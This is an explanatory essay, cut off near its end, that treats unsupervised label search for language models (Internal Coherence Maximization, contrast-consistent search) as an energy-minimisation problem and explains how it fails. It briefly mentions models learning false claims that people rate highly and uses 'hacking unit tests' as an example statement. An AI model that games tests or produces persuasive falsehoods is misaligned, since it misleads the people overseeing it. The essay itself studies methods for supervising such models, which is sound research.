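# The energy landscape of consistency-based label search, and how the search fails

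## Labels, constraints and energy

Consistency-based label search labels a dataset without human labels. A program looks for the set of labels that fits together best according to a language model, and developers then train the model on those labels. It is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a pretrained model to apply what it already knows to a task without external labels. The search picks one of two labels for every item, and many of these labels depend on one another. Physicists have studied problems of this form since the 1970s in spin glasses, which are magnetic alloys whose atoms interact in randomly mixed ways. Computer scientists call such problems constraint satisfaction problems. No published work seems to apply spin-glass theory directly to label search, so any prediction taken from physics is only a derivation until someone tests it on a language model.

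### Why label without people

People are a poor source of labels for some tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on human judgement can copy people's mistakes and can learn to produce false claims that people rate highly. They expect the problem to grow as models take on work that people cannot check.

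Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a task where the gap is easy to measure. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to pick the one the man wrote. Five human annotators managed about 60% accuracy. A language model working from labels that it had generated itself reached about 80%, which was also what it reached with golden labels, the benchmark's own reference answers. (Nobody needs a machine for guessing authors' gender. The researchers wanted a case where the model already knew more than the people supervising it.)

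The method behind that result, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each candidate set of labels a score with two parts. The main part, mutual predictability, is the sum over all items of the log-probability the model gives to an item's label when it is shown all the other labels. The other part is a penalty for breaking logical constraints, which are rules about which labels can occur together, such as "two different answers to the same question cannot both be True". The hope is that labels that follow a real concept, such as mathematical correctness, will be easy to predict from one another.

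Mutual predictability does not guarantee that labels are correct. Correctness makes labels mutually predictable, but other concepts may too. Labelling every item True also makes each label easy to guess from the rest, and Wen and colleagues added the logical constraints to block that solution.

### From labels to spins

A labelling assigns True or False to every item. We write True as $s_i = +1$ and False as $s_i = -1$, so a labelling becomes a row of spins, the physics term for variables with two possible values, up and down. With $N$ items there are $2^N$ labellings.

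The same structure appeared in philosophy well before language models. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) treated coherence as a problem of dividing a set of beliefs into accepted and rejected ones. Two beliefs that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which is satisfied if a person accepts both or rejects both. Two that clash have a negative constraint, which is satisfied if the person accepts exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one with the largest total weight $W$ of satisfied constraints. A hundred beliefs can be divided in about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ ways. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so under the usual assumptions of complexity theory no efficient method solves every case.

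Turning this into physics takes one line. Let $J_{ij}$ be the weight of the constraint between items $i$ and $j$, with a plus sign if they should agree and a minus sign if they should disagree, and define

$$E = -\sum_{(i,j)} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

A satisfied constraint of weight $w$ adds $-w$ to this sum and a broken one adds $+w$. So $E$ equals the total weight of all constraints minus $2W$, and the labelling with the highest coherence has the lowest $E$. More generally, energy here means the negative of whatever score the search maximises, so better labellings have lower energy. Physicists who study constraint satisfaction use the same convention. For example, Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, writes the energy of a logic puzzle as minus the number of satisfied clauses.

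The pairwise formula is a simplified model of the real score, mutual predictability, which conditions each label on all the others at once and does not necessarily reduce to a sum over pairs. The vocabulary of energy still applies, because it can describe any score over True/False labels.

### Three items that should agree

Three items, with a constraint of weight 1 that each pair should agree, have eight possible labellings. All-True and all-False satisfy every constraint and each have energy $-3$. Each of the other six labels one item differently from the other two, so it breaks two constraints, satisfies one and has energy $+1$.

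A ground state is a labelling with the lowest energy, and this example has two. A search that changes one label at a time must pass through a labelling with energy $+1$ to get from one to the other, and this rise of 4 is the barrier between them.

Whether a search crosses a barrier depends on its temperature $T$. In physics, temperature sets how often a system sits in a state of higher energy, through the Gibbs distribution:

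$$P(s) \propto e^{-E(s)/T}.$$

For the three agreeing items, the two ground states have 95% of the probability at $T = 1$ and just under half at $T = 4$. Each ground state is still more probable than any other single labelling at $T = 4$, but there are six others. The entropy of a group of states is the logarithm of their number, so it is $\ln 6$ for the six worse labellings and $\ln 2$ for the two best. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, sometimes accepts a worse labelling, and does so less often as the temperature falls.

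### Three items that should all disagree

If each pair should instead disagree, no labelling satisfies all three constraints. Once the first two items have opposite labels, the third must match one of them, because there are only two labels.

Wietek (2017), in *Topological states of matter in frustrated quantum magnetism*, uses this triangle as the basic example of the problem in magnets and notes that six of its eight states tie for the lowest energy. With weights of 1, those six each break one constraint and have energy $-1$. The other two, all-True and all-False, break all three constraints and have energy $+3$.

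Physicists call a set of interactions frustrated when no labelling satisfies all of them. *Nobel Lecture* (Parisi, 2023) gives the example of three people choosing tables. John and Fred want to sit together, as do Fred and Bob, but John and Bob cannot stand each other, so any seating leaves someone unhappy. A closed loop of pairwise constraints is frustrated if the product of the signs of its interactions is negative, a test that *Frustration* (Diep and Giacomini, 2019) takes from the physicist Gérard Toulouse. The product is negative when the loop has an odd number of "should disagree" constraints, and the seating example has one.

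Unlike the two ground states in the agreeing example, the six tied labellings are connected by single-label changes that leave the energy the same. Changing the first label of True-True-False gives False-True-False, changing the third then gives False-True-True, and so on around a ring of all six. Ground states can therefore be separated by a barrier or form a flat region, in which a search can drift indefinitely because every labelling has the same energy.

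Ties can multiply quickly in larger systems. On a flat lattice built from such triangles, Wietek arranges two thirds of the spins so that each remaining spin has equal numbers of up and down neighbours and can point either way without changing the energy. That gives at least $2^{N/3}$ ground states for $N$ spins, or $2^{100}$ for 300 spins. Frustration doesn't always produce this many. If one of the three disagreements in the triangle has only half the weight of the others, the best labellings all break that one, and just two ground states remain. A language model's log-probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal by chance, so, apart from ties caused by a symmetry, near-ties are probably more common than exact ties in real label search.

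### Which side is True?

The most important symmetry in the formula for $E$ is that reversing every label leaves each product $s_i s_j$ unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. If only agreement and disagreement count, a labelling and its complete reversal therefore have the same score, regardless of how large the dataset is or how sensible the constraints are. Thagard and Verbeurgt's positive constraints have this property by definition, since rejecting both beliefs satisfies them just as accepting both does.

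The overlap between two labellings $s$ and $t$ expresses how far apart they are:

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i t_i .$$

The overlap $q$ runs from $-1$ (every label opposite) through 0 (chance) to $+1$ (identical). Parisi uses the same quantity to compare two copies of a spin glass. When $t$ is the golden labelling, $q = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so 80% accuracy is an overlap of 0.6. A perfectly reversed labelling has overlap $-1$ and accuracy zero, even though it sorts the items into the correct two groups.

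Something outside the agreement structure has to determine which group is True. Evaluations of contrast-consistent search used golden labels for this. That earlier method looks inside a model for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, but its training objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means True. Wen and colleagues tried both ends and reported the better accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues also oriented their unsupervised probes by whichever end performed better. This is harmless on a benchmark but impossible on a task with no golden labels.

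Whether a logical constraint breaks the symmetry depends on its form. A penalty for "these two answers are both True" is $(1+s_i)(1+s_j)/4$, which equals 1 when both are True and 0 otherwise. Its expansion contains linear terms in $s_i$ and $s_j$, which change sign when every label is reversed. For example, if three rival answers to one question are labeled True-False-False, the constraint is satisfied, but the reversed labeling, False-True-True, violates it because two rivals are True. A constraint that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels does not break the symmetry, because reversing every label in a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, with worse items above better ones.

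Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair for hacking unit tests (cheating on the checks that software must pass) and writing correct code. The constraints allow 4 of the 16 possible labellings. If the model's predictions link honesty with correct code, two of these fit best, and each reverses every label in the other. The labelling that favours honesty scores higher only because the model gives a higher probability to the claims that honesty and correct code are more harmless both being True than to both being False.

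A small bias of this kind determines which labelling is best, but a search may still fail to find it. In the earlier example of three items that should agree, each True label now lowers the energy by 0.5 and each False label raises it by 0.5. The table gives the resulting energies, computed directly for these toy cases.

| Labels | Number of labellings | All should agree | All should disagree | All should agree, with a lean to True |
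|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 True | 1 | −3 | +3 | −4.5 |
| 2 True, 1 False | 3 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 1 True, 2 False | 3 | +1 | −1 | +1.5 |
| 3 False | 1 | −3 | +3 | −1.5 |

With the lean, all-True is the only ground state. All-False has become a metastable state, meaning that no single label change lowers its energy, though a lower-energy labelling exists. To leave all-False, a search has to let the energy rise from $-1.5$ to $+1.5$. A search that always makes the single change that lowers the energy most moves from any labelling with one True to all-False and stays there. The basin of a low-energy labelling is the set of starting labellings from which such a search ends in it. The basin of all-False, the wrong answer, contains four of the eight possible starts, the same number as the basin of all-True, the right answer.

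### Three failures that look alike

A search can finish with wrong labels for three quite different reasons, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing them.

- Several labellings tie for best, the true one among them, and the search returned another. The complete reversal is the simplest case.
- A false labelling scores better than the true one, and the search found it.
- The true labelling scores best, but the search stopped before reaching it.

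From outside, each failure looks like a consistent set of labels with poor accuracy, and an experiment by Canavan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell which has occurred. They took political statements with two unrelated sets of reference labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning, and prompted a model for factual correctness. Nearly every method they tried returned labels closer to political leaning than to factual correctness. They attribute this to salience, which is how strongly a concept organises the model's predictions compared with rival concepts.

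This suggests that a false labelling scored best, but the experiment measured agreement with the two sets of reference labels and did not compare the scores of the two labellings. One of the failing methods takes the direction of greatest variation in the model's internal activity. That direction has an exact solution, so a search that stopped early can't explain this method's failure. The tested method closest to label search repeatedly relabels the data using its own previous answers as examples, and either the second or the third failure would fit its result.

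The third failure seems to occur in practice. Wen and colleagues report that starting with random labels on every item often traps their search in a poor labelling, and they start from a few labelled items instead.

These failures need different remedies. A tie between a labelling and its reversal needs a single piece of outside information, perhaps one trusted label. A search that stopped early needs a better start, a slower fall in temperature or more computing time. If a false labelling scores best, more computing time only makes the search more likely to find it, so the remedy has to change the score or add constraints that the false labelling breaks. On a task that people cannot judge, there are no golden labels to reveal errors, and Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could then go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

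## How Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels

Whether a search ends in one of these failures depends partly on how it moves from one labelling to the next. Wen and colleagues took the idea for Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) from simulated annealing. ICM differs from standard simulated annealing in several ways, some of which affect what "energy" and "temperature" mean.

### The score and the search

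For a set $D$ of labelled items, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

Here $P$ is mutual predictability, which the program computes one item at a time by putting all the other labelled items into the model's prompt. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so $P$ is at most zero. The second part, $I$, counts contradictions, adding 1 for every $i$ and $j$ whose labels break a logical constraint. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$ and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search moves too slowly.

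The search begins with $K = 8$ items, which get random labels. With no labelled items at all, the model has too little context to understand the task and does barely better than chance. Eight was a compromise between that and the trap of starting with random labels on everything. After repairing any contradictions among these eight, the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks an item, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled items that share a constraint with a labelled one are much more likely to come up (by a factor of 100, for example).
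2. It gives the item whichever label the model finds most probable, given all the other current labels.
3. It runs a repair routine called ConsistencyFix. This takes a contradictory pair, tries every consistent combination of labels for the two items, and adopts the best-scoring combination if that raises $U$. It then looks for another contradictory pair, up to a fixed number of times.
4. It compares the new set with the old one. If $U$ has risen, it keeps the new set. If $U$ has changed by $\Delta \le 0$, it keeps the new set with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

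The program makes repairs before it decides whether to keep a new label, because a correct new label may contradict older labels that are wrong. This order lets the program change the older labels first.

The temperature at iteration $n$ is

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\log n}\right).$$

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 3.0 by the 10th iteration, 1.8 by the 100th and 1.3 by the 1,000th. It never reaches its floor of 0.01, since that would take around $10^{438}$ iterations.

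These temperatures are lower than they look because the score multiplies log-probabilities by 50. A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A temperature of 10 corresponds to 0.2 nats of mutual predictability, and a temperature of 1.3 to about 0.03 nats.

Step 4 also compares sets of different sizes, which standard annealing doesn't do. Every new label adds a negative term to $P$, so adding an item lowers $U$ unless the new label makes the older ones easier to predict. Ignoring any effect on older labels, adding a label with a probability of 90% lowers $U$ by 5.3 at $\alpha = 50$. The program would accept this drop 59% of the time at the first iteration and about 5% of the time at the hundredth. With $\alpha = 20$, the acceptance rate at the hundredth iteration is 31%. This fits a remark by Wen and colleagues that a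 large $\alpha$ can make the search reject new labels too often. Their runs on 128 items took between 2.0 and 3.9 iterations per item, depending on the dataset. Since doubtful labels lower $U$ more, the items labeled early are probably the ones that are easy for the model.

### Mutual predictability as a pseudo-likelihood

The energy of a labelling under ICM is $-U = -\alpha P + I$. The second term is a count, but the first is less familiar as an energy.

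Statisticians call a sum like $P$ a log pseudo-likelihood. According to *Inverse statistical problems* (2017), Julian Besag developed the approach in 1974 for data with spatial dependencies. It takes less computation than the true probability of a whole configuration, which requires a normalising sum over all $2^N$ configurations, because each conditional probability compares just two. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) draws the same analogy between ICM's score and pseudo-likelihood.

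For the pairwise model of the previous section, the conditional probability has a simple form, which *Inverse Ising inference using all the data* (2011) gives as

$$p(s_i \mid \text{all other labels}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 s_i h_i}}, \qquad h_i = b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j$$

at a temperature of 1. The quantity $h_i$ is the local field, the summed influence of all the other labels on item $i$ plus the item's own lean $b_i$ towards True or False. If the label agrees with a field of strength 1, its probability is 88%. With no field it is 50%, and against a field of strength 1 it is 12%. Taking logarithms and adding up gives

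$$P = -\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-2 s_i h_i}\right).$$

So $P$ is close to zero when every label agrees with a strong field. Machine-learning researchers would recognise $s_i h_i$ as a margin, which measures how far an item lies on the right side of a decision boundary. A researcher who commented on the announcement by Wen and colleagues had tried a version of the idea using linear probes on a model's internal activity, and concluded that it looked like margin maximisation.

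Statisticians use pseudo-likelihood to estimate parameters. They hold the data fixed and vary $J_{ij}$ and $b_i$ until the data become as predictable as possible, which recovers the right parameters given enough data. ICM instead holds the model fixed and varies the labels, so that guarantee doesn't apply. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) makes a similar point about sentences. Under a fixed model, the product of the conditional probabilities can score different sentences, but it can't be used as the probability of the whole sentence.

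### Four statements about honesty and code

Wen and colleagues use an example small enough to search by hand, with two statements comparing lying and honesty and two comparing hacking unit tests and writing correct code. The numbers here come from a toy model, not a language model. Suppose that "lying is more harmless" and "hacking is more harmless" should get the same label, with weight 0.5, and likewise "honesty is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless". Suppose also that "lying is more harmless" and "correct code is more harmless" should get different labels, again with weight 0.5, and likewise "honesty is more harmless" and "hacking is more harmless". No statement favors either label on its own. The two statements about each topic must get opposite labels.

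Start with two random labels instead of eight: False for lying and True for hacking. The search then happens to draw the honesty statement.

| Stage | Lying is more harmless | Honesty is more harmless | Hacking is more harmless | Correct code is more harmless | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | False | – | True | – | −2.63 |
| Most probable label for honesty | False | False | True | – | −2.32 |
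| After repair | True | False | True | – | −0.75 |
| Most probable label for correct code | True | False | True | False | −0.51 |

The program labels the honesty statement False because it should have the opposite label from the hacking statement, which is labeled True. The statements about honesty and lying are then both labeled False, which is a contradiction. Of the two consistent ways to label them, calling lying more harmless fits far better with the label on hacking, so the repair changes a correct label. $U$ has now risen by about 94 units since the start, and the program accepts the change. The last statement then gets a label that fits the others, which adds another 12 units.

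The final labelling satisfies both constraints and ties for the best score in this toy model, but every label is wrong. The same random start would have led to the correct labelling if the search had drawn the statement about correct code before the one about honesty. A slight bias towards the honest statements would break the tie but wouldn't necessarily correct the labels in this run. Every item in the final labelling would still have its most probable label, so step 2 would assign the same labels again at any temperature.

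### How little the penalty weighs

The penalty for the contradiction in the second row of the table hardly mattered. The double sum in $I$ counts each contradictory pair twice, as $(i,j)$ and as $(j,i)$, so one contradiction adds 2 to $I$. With $\alpha = 50$, this equals $2/50 = 0.04$ nats of mutual predictability. Raising the probability of a single label from 50% to 52% would offset it. With $\alpha = 20$, a rise from 50% to about 55% would be enough.

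The same arithmetic applies to giving every item the same label, which is the solution the constraints are supposed to block. In a dataset of comparisons where every pair of responses appears in both orders, labelling all $N$ items True breaks $N/2$ constraints, for a penalty of $N$ units, or 0.02 nats per item. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 95% in the all-True labelling and 80% in the correct one. The log-probability of the all-True labelling is then 0.17 nats per item higher, more than eight times the penalty.

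Wen and colleagues report that simply maximising $U$ during the search still leaves many inconsistent labels, so they added ConsistencyFix. The repair routine, rather than the penalty, therefore seems to enforce the constraints.

In the published pseudocode, however, ConsistencyFix adopts a repair only if $U$ rises, so a contradictory pair of labels stays if it is more predictable than every consistent alternative by more than 0.04 nats. My best guess is that the repair is enough anyway because the search tends to draw linked items early, when the labels in the prompt are still a mixture of True and False and give the model little basis for predicting the same label everywhere. The code that produced the results may also enforce repairs more strictly than the pseudocode.

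The consistency constraints matter on some tasks. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the search nearly always collapsed to a single label on Alpaca, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, collapse was rare and results were only moderately worse. They conclude that mutual predictability is the more important ingredient. In the discussion of their announcement, however, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments became more sceptical that mutual predictability contributed much, and someone who had been replicating the method thought consistency was a much larger factor. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tested simpler methods to find out which ingredients matter, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

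### A score that compares neighbours

Mutual predictability differs from the probability of the whole labelling in a way that matters for finding the truth. Suppose the model's conditional probabilities all come from one joint distribution $p(s)$ over labellings. Write $s^{(i)}$ for the labelling that differs from $s$ only in item $i$. Then

$$P(s) = -\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{p(s^{(i)})}{p(s)}\right).$$

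The formula compares a labelling only with its $N$ nearest neighbours. A labelling can be very improbable overall and still score close to zero if changing any single label would make it even less probable.

An example about sauces, adapted from Qiu and colleagues, shows this. They imagine asking which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, have a probability of 0.175 each. If one answer is mayonnaise, the other must be too, so mayonnaise on both has a mutual predictability of 0. Mustard with ketchup has −2 (Qiu and colleagues use base-2 logarithms), because each answer leaves two equally likely options for the other. Mayonnaise on both is also the most probable combination, so the two measures agree here.

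If the probability of mayonnaise on both falls to 0.02 and the other four probabilities rise to 0.245 each, mayonnaise on both becomes over twelve times less probable than mustard with ketchup. The mutual predictability scores are still 0 and −2.

Qiu and colleagues prefer a different objective, which they call coherence. It sums the log-probability of each label given only the labels before it. If the order of the items makes no difference, this sum equals the log-probability of the entire labelling. They argue that coherence and mutual predictability nearly coincide when there are many weakly dependent items, because the prompt soon contains everything that further labels could add.

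This seems right for large datasets, except that mutual predictability almost entirely leaves out how likely a concept was before any labels were seen. If one of several concepts generated the labels, the log-probability of the whole labelling includes that concept's prior probability. Mutual predictability mostly omits it because the other labels already reveal the concept. Being 1,000 times less likely beforehand lowers a concept's total log-probability by 6.9 nats, which is 0.007 nats per item for 1,000 items. The omission can therefore decide between two concepts only if they make the labels almost equally predictable.

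Pseudo-likelihood can also create traps that the pairwise energy doesn't have. Take two items that should agree with weight 1, where the first has a lean of 1.2 towards False and the second a lean of 1 towards False. Direct calculation gives:

| First item, second item | Pairwise energy | Energy from mutual predictability, $-P$ |
|---|---|---|
| True, True | 1.2 | 1.61 |
| False, True | 0.8 | 4.53 |
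| True, False | 1.2 | 5.11 |
| False, False | −3.2 | 0.03 |

Both energies are lowest when both items are False. Under the pairwise energy, a search starting from True-True can change the first label and then the second, lowering the energy each time. Under $-P$, True-True is a metastable state. Changing the first label makes that label slightly more probable but makes the second one very improbable, and $P$ falls by 2.9 nats. ICM would propose this change at step 2 and almost certainly reject it at step 4, because the chance of accepting it is less than one in a million even at the starting temperature. The accept rule, which is meant to protect good labellings, therefore traps the search at True-True. The toy model can't show whether such traps are common with real language models.

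### Relabelling in folds

The version described so far needs every labelled item to fit in a single prompt and handles one item at a time. Both are impractical for training a commercial assistant, where one example can run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore designed a scalable variant that trains a model on the labels instead of putting them in a prompt.

Internal Coherence Maximization starts by having the model label every item without examples. It then divides the dataset at random into $F$ parts, or folds, keeping items that share a constraint together. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in the other folds and uses this copy to relabel the fold. If linked items end up with contradictory labels, it keeps the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to fit. It then merges the new labels, trains the main model on them and begins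 another round.

Training one copy per fold takes much less compute than training one per item, which exact mutual predictability would require. But each label then depends only on labels outside its fold.

The two versions differ more than this description suggests. The scalable variant has no temperature, never computes $U$ and never rejects a change. It also starts with model-generated labels on every item, a kind of start that Wen and colleagues found often trapped the original version. The main model learns from each round's labels, so the standard for judging labels changes between rounds. A wrong label that goes into training may look more plausible afterwards. Because the energy landscape changes in this way, even a search that improved the labels at every step by the current standard could end with worse labels by the original model's standard.

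Qiu and colleagues describe a similar scheme that avoids this last problem. In each round, they train the original model on a large random portion of the current labels and resample the rest. They warn that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to "model collapse".

Changing many labels at once can also make them flip back and forth. Suppose two items should agree, but one is labeled True and the other False. If the program updates only one of them, they agree. If it updates both at the same time, each takes the other's old label, so they still disagree, and the next update swaps them back.

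In a pairwise model with symmetric influences ($J_{ij} = J_{ji}$), this is as bad as it gets. Leave out the leans for simplicity, let every item take the sign of its local field at the same moment, and define a quantity that compares two successive rounds:

$$L_t = -\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, s_i(t)\, s_j(t-1).$$

Because the influences are symmetric, the change in one round is

$$L_{t+1} - L_t = -\sum_i \left[s_i(t+1) - s_i(t-1)\right] h_i(t).$$

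The new label $s_i(t+1)$ has the same sign as $h_i(t)$, so no term in this sum can raise $L$. Ignoring ties, where the field is exactly zero, $L$ keeps falling until every label equals its value two rounds earlier. The process therefore either settles on one labelling or alternates forever between two.

The folds weaken this effect. Items in the same fold don't influence each other, and the random division changes every round, so an exact alternation is unlikely to last. I expect a group of contested items to keep changing labels instead, while the rest settle. This is a prediction from the toy model, and it would be easy to test by comparing each round's labels with those from each of the previous two rounds.

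### When there is no energy to descend

The argument about alternation relied on symmetric influences, meaning that item $i$ affects item $j$ exactly as much as $j$ affects $i$. In a physical system, this symmetry follows from having a single energy function. With a language model, the influences need not be symmetric.

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example of inconsistent probability estimates using two words, each of which can be "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 90% chance of being "yes", and the first word a 90% chance of being "yes" if the second is. The probability that both are "yes" is then 0.81. Suppose the same model also gives the first word a 10% chance of being "yes", and the second a 10% chance if the first is. By these estimates, the probability that both are "yes" is 0.01. Each estimate is a valid probability on its own, but no joint distribution can produce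 all four.

This problem also appears in ordinary statistics. When researchers fit a pairwise model one variable at a time, the estimate of how $j$ influences $i$ may differ from the estimate of how $i$ influences $j$. *Convenient Interface to Inverse Ising (ConIII)* (2018), which describes a software package for such models, averages the two. *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied* (2013) points to a cleaner solution, since conditional probabilities derived from one global energy function are always consistent with one another. Language models don't derive theirs that way, and even the order of the labels in the prompt can change the answer. $U$ is therefore a well-defined function of the labels only if the program fixes the order or averages over orders.

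Asymmetric influences can keep a search moving forever, even when it changes one label at a time. Suppose the first item is pulled toward agreeing with the second, and the second toward disagreeing with the first, both with weight 1. Starting from True-True, the second item changes to False, and the first changes to match it, giving False-False. The second then changes to True, and the first changes to match it again, which returns the search to True-True. No energy function can decrease at every step of this cycle, because it must have the same value each time the labels return to True-True.

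ICM's score is still well defined in this example. In all four labellings one item agrees with its field and the other opposes it, so $P$ is always −2.25. The accept rule allows every change because $\Delta = 0$, and the search cycles among labellings with equal scores. In less symmetrical cases, the accept rule makes large falls in $U$ unlikely. Methods that relabel without such a rule lack this protection.

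Standard annealing methods propose changes in both directions and use the temperature to decide which to keep. ICM proposes only the label that the model currently favours, so some changes can't be directly reversed. The Gibbs distribution from physics therefore doesn't describe how often the search visits each set of labels, even with the accept rule. The temperature in ICM's formula is best understood as a tolerance for falls in the score.

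Relabelling without an accept step can either pick labels at random according to their probabilities or always take the most probable one, and the two versions behave differently. The random version is Gibbs sampling. Qiu and colleagues prove that it converges to a distribution concentrated on high-coherence labellings if the order in which the model receives the labels makes no difference. They say that this condition holds only approximately for language models and that nobody has formally bounded the error. They still expect the method to reach good labellings in practice, but the proof doesn't show this.

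Even without the condition, repeated resampling settles into a unique long-run distribution as long as every label always has some chance of being picked. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, describe this distribution as a compromise among all the model's conditional probabilities. It may not match any of them exactly, and according to *The Multiple Quantile Graphical Model* (2016), it depends on the order in which the program updates the variables. *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) notes that statisticians are still studying what such distributions look like.

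A compromise can be useful. Choi and colleagues asked a small language model for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. Numbers produced separately were heavily biased towards some values, and in one long list each number depended too much on earlier ones. Resampling 16 numbers one at a time, with the other 15 shown in a new random order each time, substantially reduced both problems in the base model. It worked less well in a version trained to follow instructions, whose biases carried over to the resampled numbers.

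The compromise can also drift toward the style of a minority of the answers. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of resampling on a model's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, and the scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model ended up with phrases like "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say that they picked a setup where the effect was especially clear, and that two others pointed the same way less consistently. They measured style, not accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the same drift would make labels false.

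## The view that truth is one of a few best-scoring labellings

A search for consistent labels is useful only if there is some reason for the best-scoring labels to be true. One proposed reason is that language models contain very few concepts that behave like truth. The energy landscape would then have only a few ground states, including the true labelling, and a little outside information would be enough to identify it.

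### A direction that behaves like truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to recover the knowledge in a model about a question even when the model's answer is wrong. A model trained on human text may repeat common misconceptions, but truth is useful for predicting text, so the model may still represent it internally. A statement and its negation also have opposite truth values, and anyone can check whether a feature follows this pattern without labels. Burns and colleagues argue that few other features in a model are likely to do so.

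Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out every yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's internal activity for each version as a list of numbers, $\phi$. It then subtracts the average "Yes" list from every "Yes" list, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the answer word itself would be the most obvious difference between the two versions. Finally, it trains a probe, a simple formula that turns $\phi$ into a probability that the statement is true:

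$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi + b)}}.$$

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the direction $\theta$ and the offset $b$. The aim is to minimise the average, over all questions, of

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes it to reject one version firmly. Answering 50% throughout gives a loss of 0.25, while confident and opposite answers give 0.

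The loss alone gives very little information about which answers are right. With $n$ questions there are $2^n$ ways to give confident, opposite answers, and all of them have zero loss. Arbitrary features can produce such answers too, so any narrowing down has to come from the model. Perhaps only a few of the labellings correspond to a direction that stands out in its activity.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this view. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on golden labels. A cruder method, which takes the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ most, reached 70.1%, and CCS sometimes worked with a single question. If truth were one of thousands of equally prominent features, methods this simple would be unlikely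 to find it.

They also tried opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. For one model, this cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The model seems to have kept knowledge that its misled answers didn't reflect. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on its behaviour, so the prompt may have been unfamiliar rather than misleading.

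The loss can't tell a labelling from its reversal, so Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to do so. If half of all statements are true, independently of one another, then "A and B" is true a quarter of the time. Correct labels would mark 25% of such conjunctions True. Reversed labels would mark 75% True, which can't be right because a conjunction can't be true more often than either of its parts.

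### Three hypotheses about more capable models

Burns also sketched how this approach might work for a future model that knows more than people do. The plan depends on three hypotheses:

- The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Tracking whether a statement is true, or whether people would believe it, often helps to predict text. Tracking whether one particular celebrity would believe it rarely does.
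- Researchers can list these features by finding one, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
- One of the features is the model's own view of what is true, so picking it out takes only a few more bits of information.

Burns guessed that one to three bits would remain at this stage, and thought that even ten would be manageable. Since $k$ bits can distinguish $2^k$ possibilities, one to three bits would mean two to eight ground states, and ten bits would mean 1,024. Both numbers are tiny compared with the $2^N$ possible labellings.

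Getting those few bits may take many trusted labels, because a label can only separate two candidate labellings if they disagree about that item. If they agree on 95% of items, it takes 20 randomly chosen labels on average to find one disagreement. Researchers who already have both labellings could label only the disputed items, but this may not help on the tasks that matter most. If one candidate is the truth and the other is what people would say, the disputed items are exactly the ones that people get wrong.

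For this case, Burns suggests a test that doesn't use labels. On questions that nobody can answer, a feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view could still be confident. The test only needs some questions on which people clearly have no opinion, so it can work even though people are often confidently wrong. It assumes that the model represents human ignorance as uncertainty, and not as a guess at what people would say if pressed.

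### Many directions, perhaps one labelling

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, partially tested the first two hypotheses by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, and the drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. If truth corresponded to a single direction, accuracy should have collapsed after the first round. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits.

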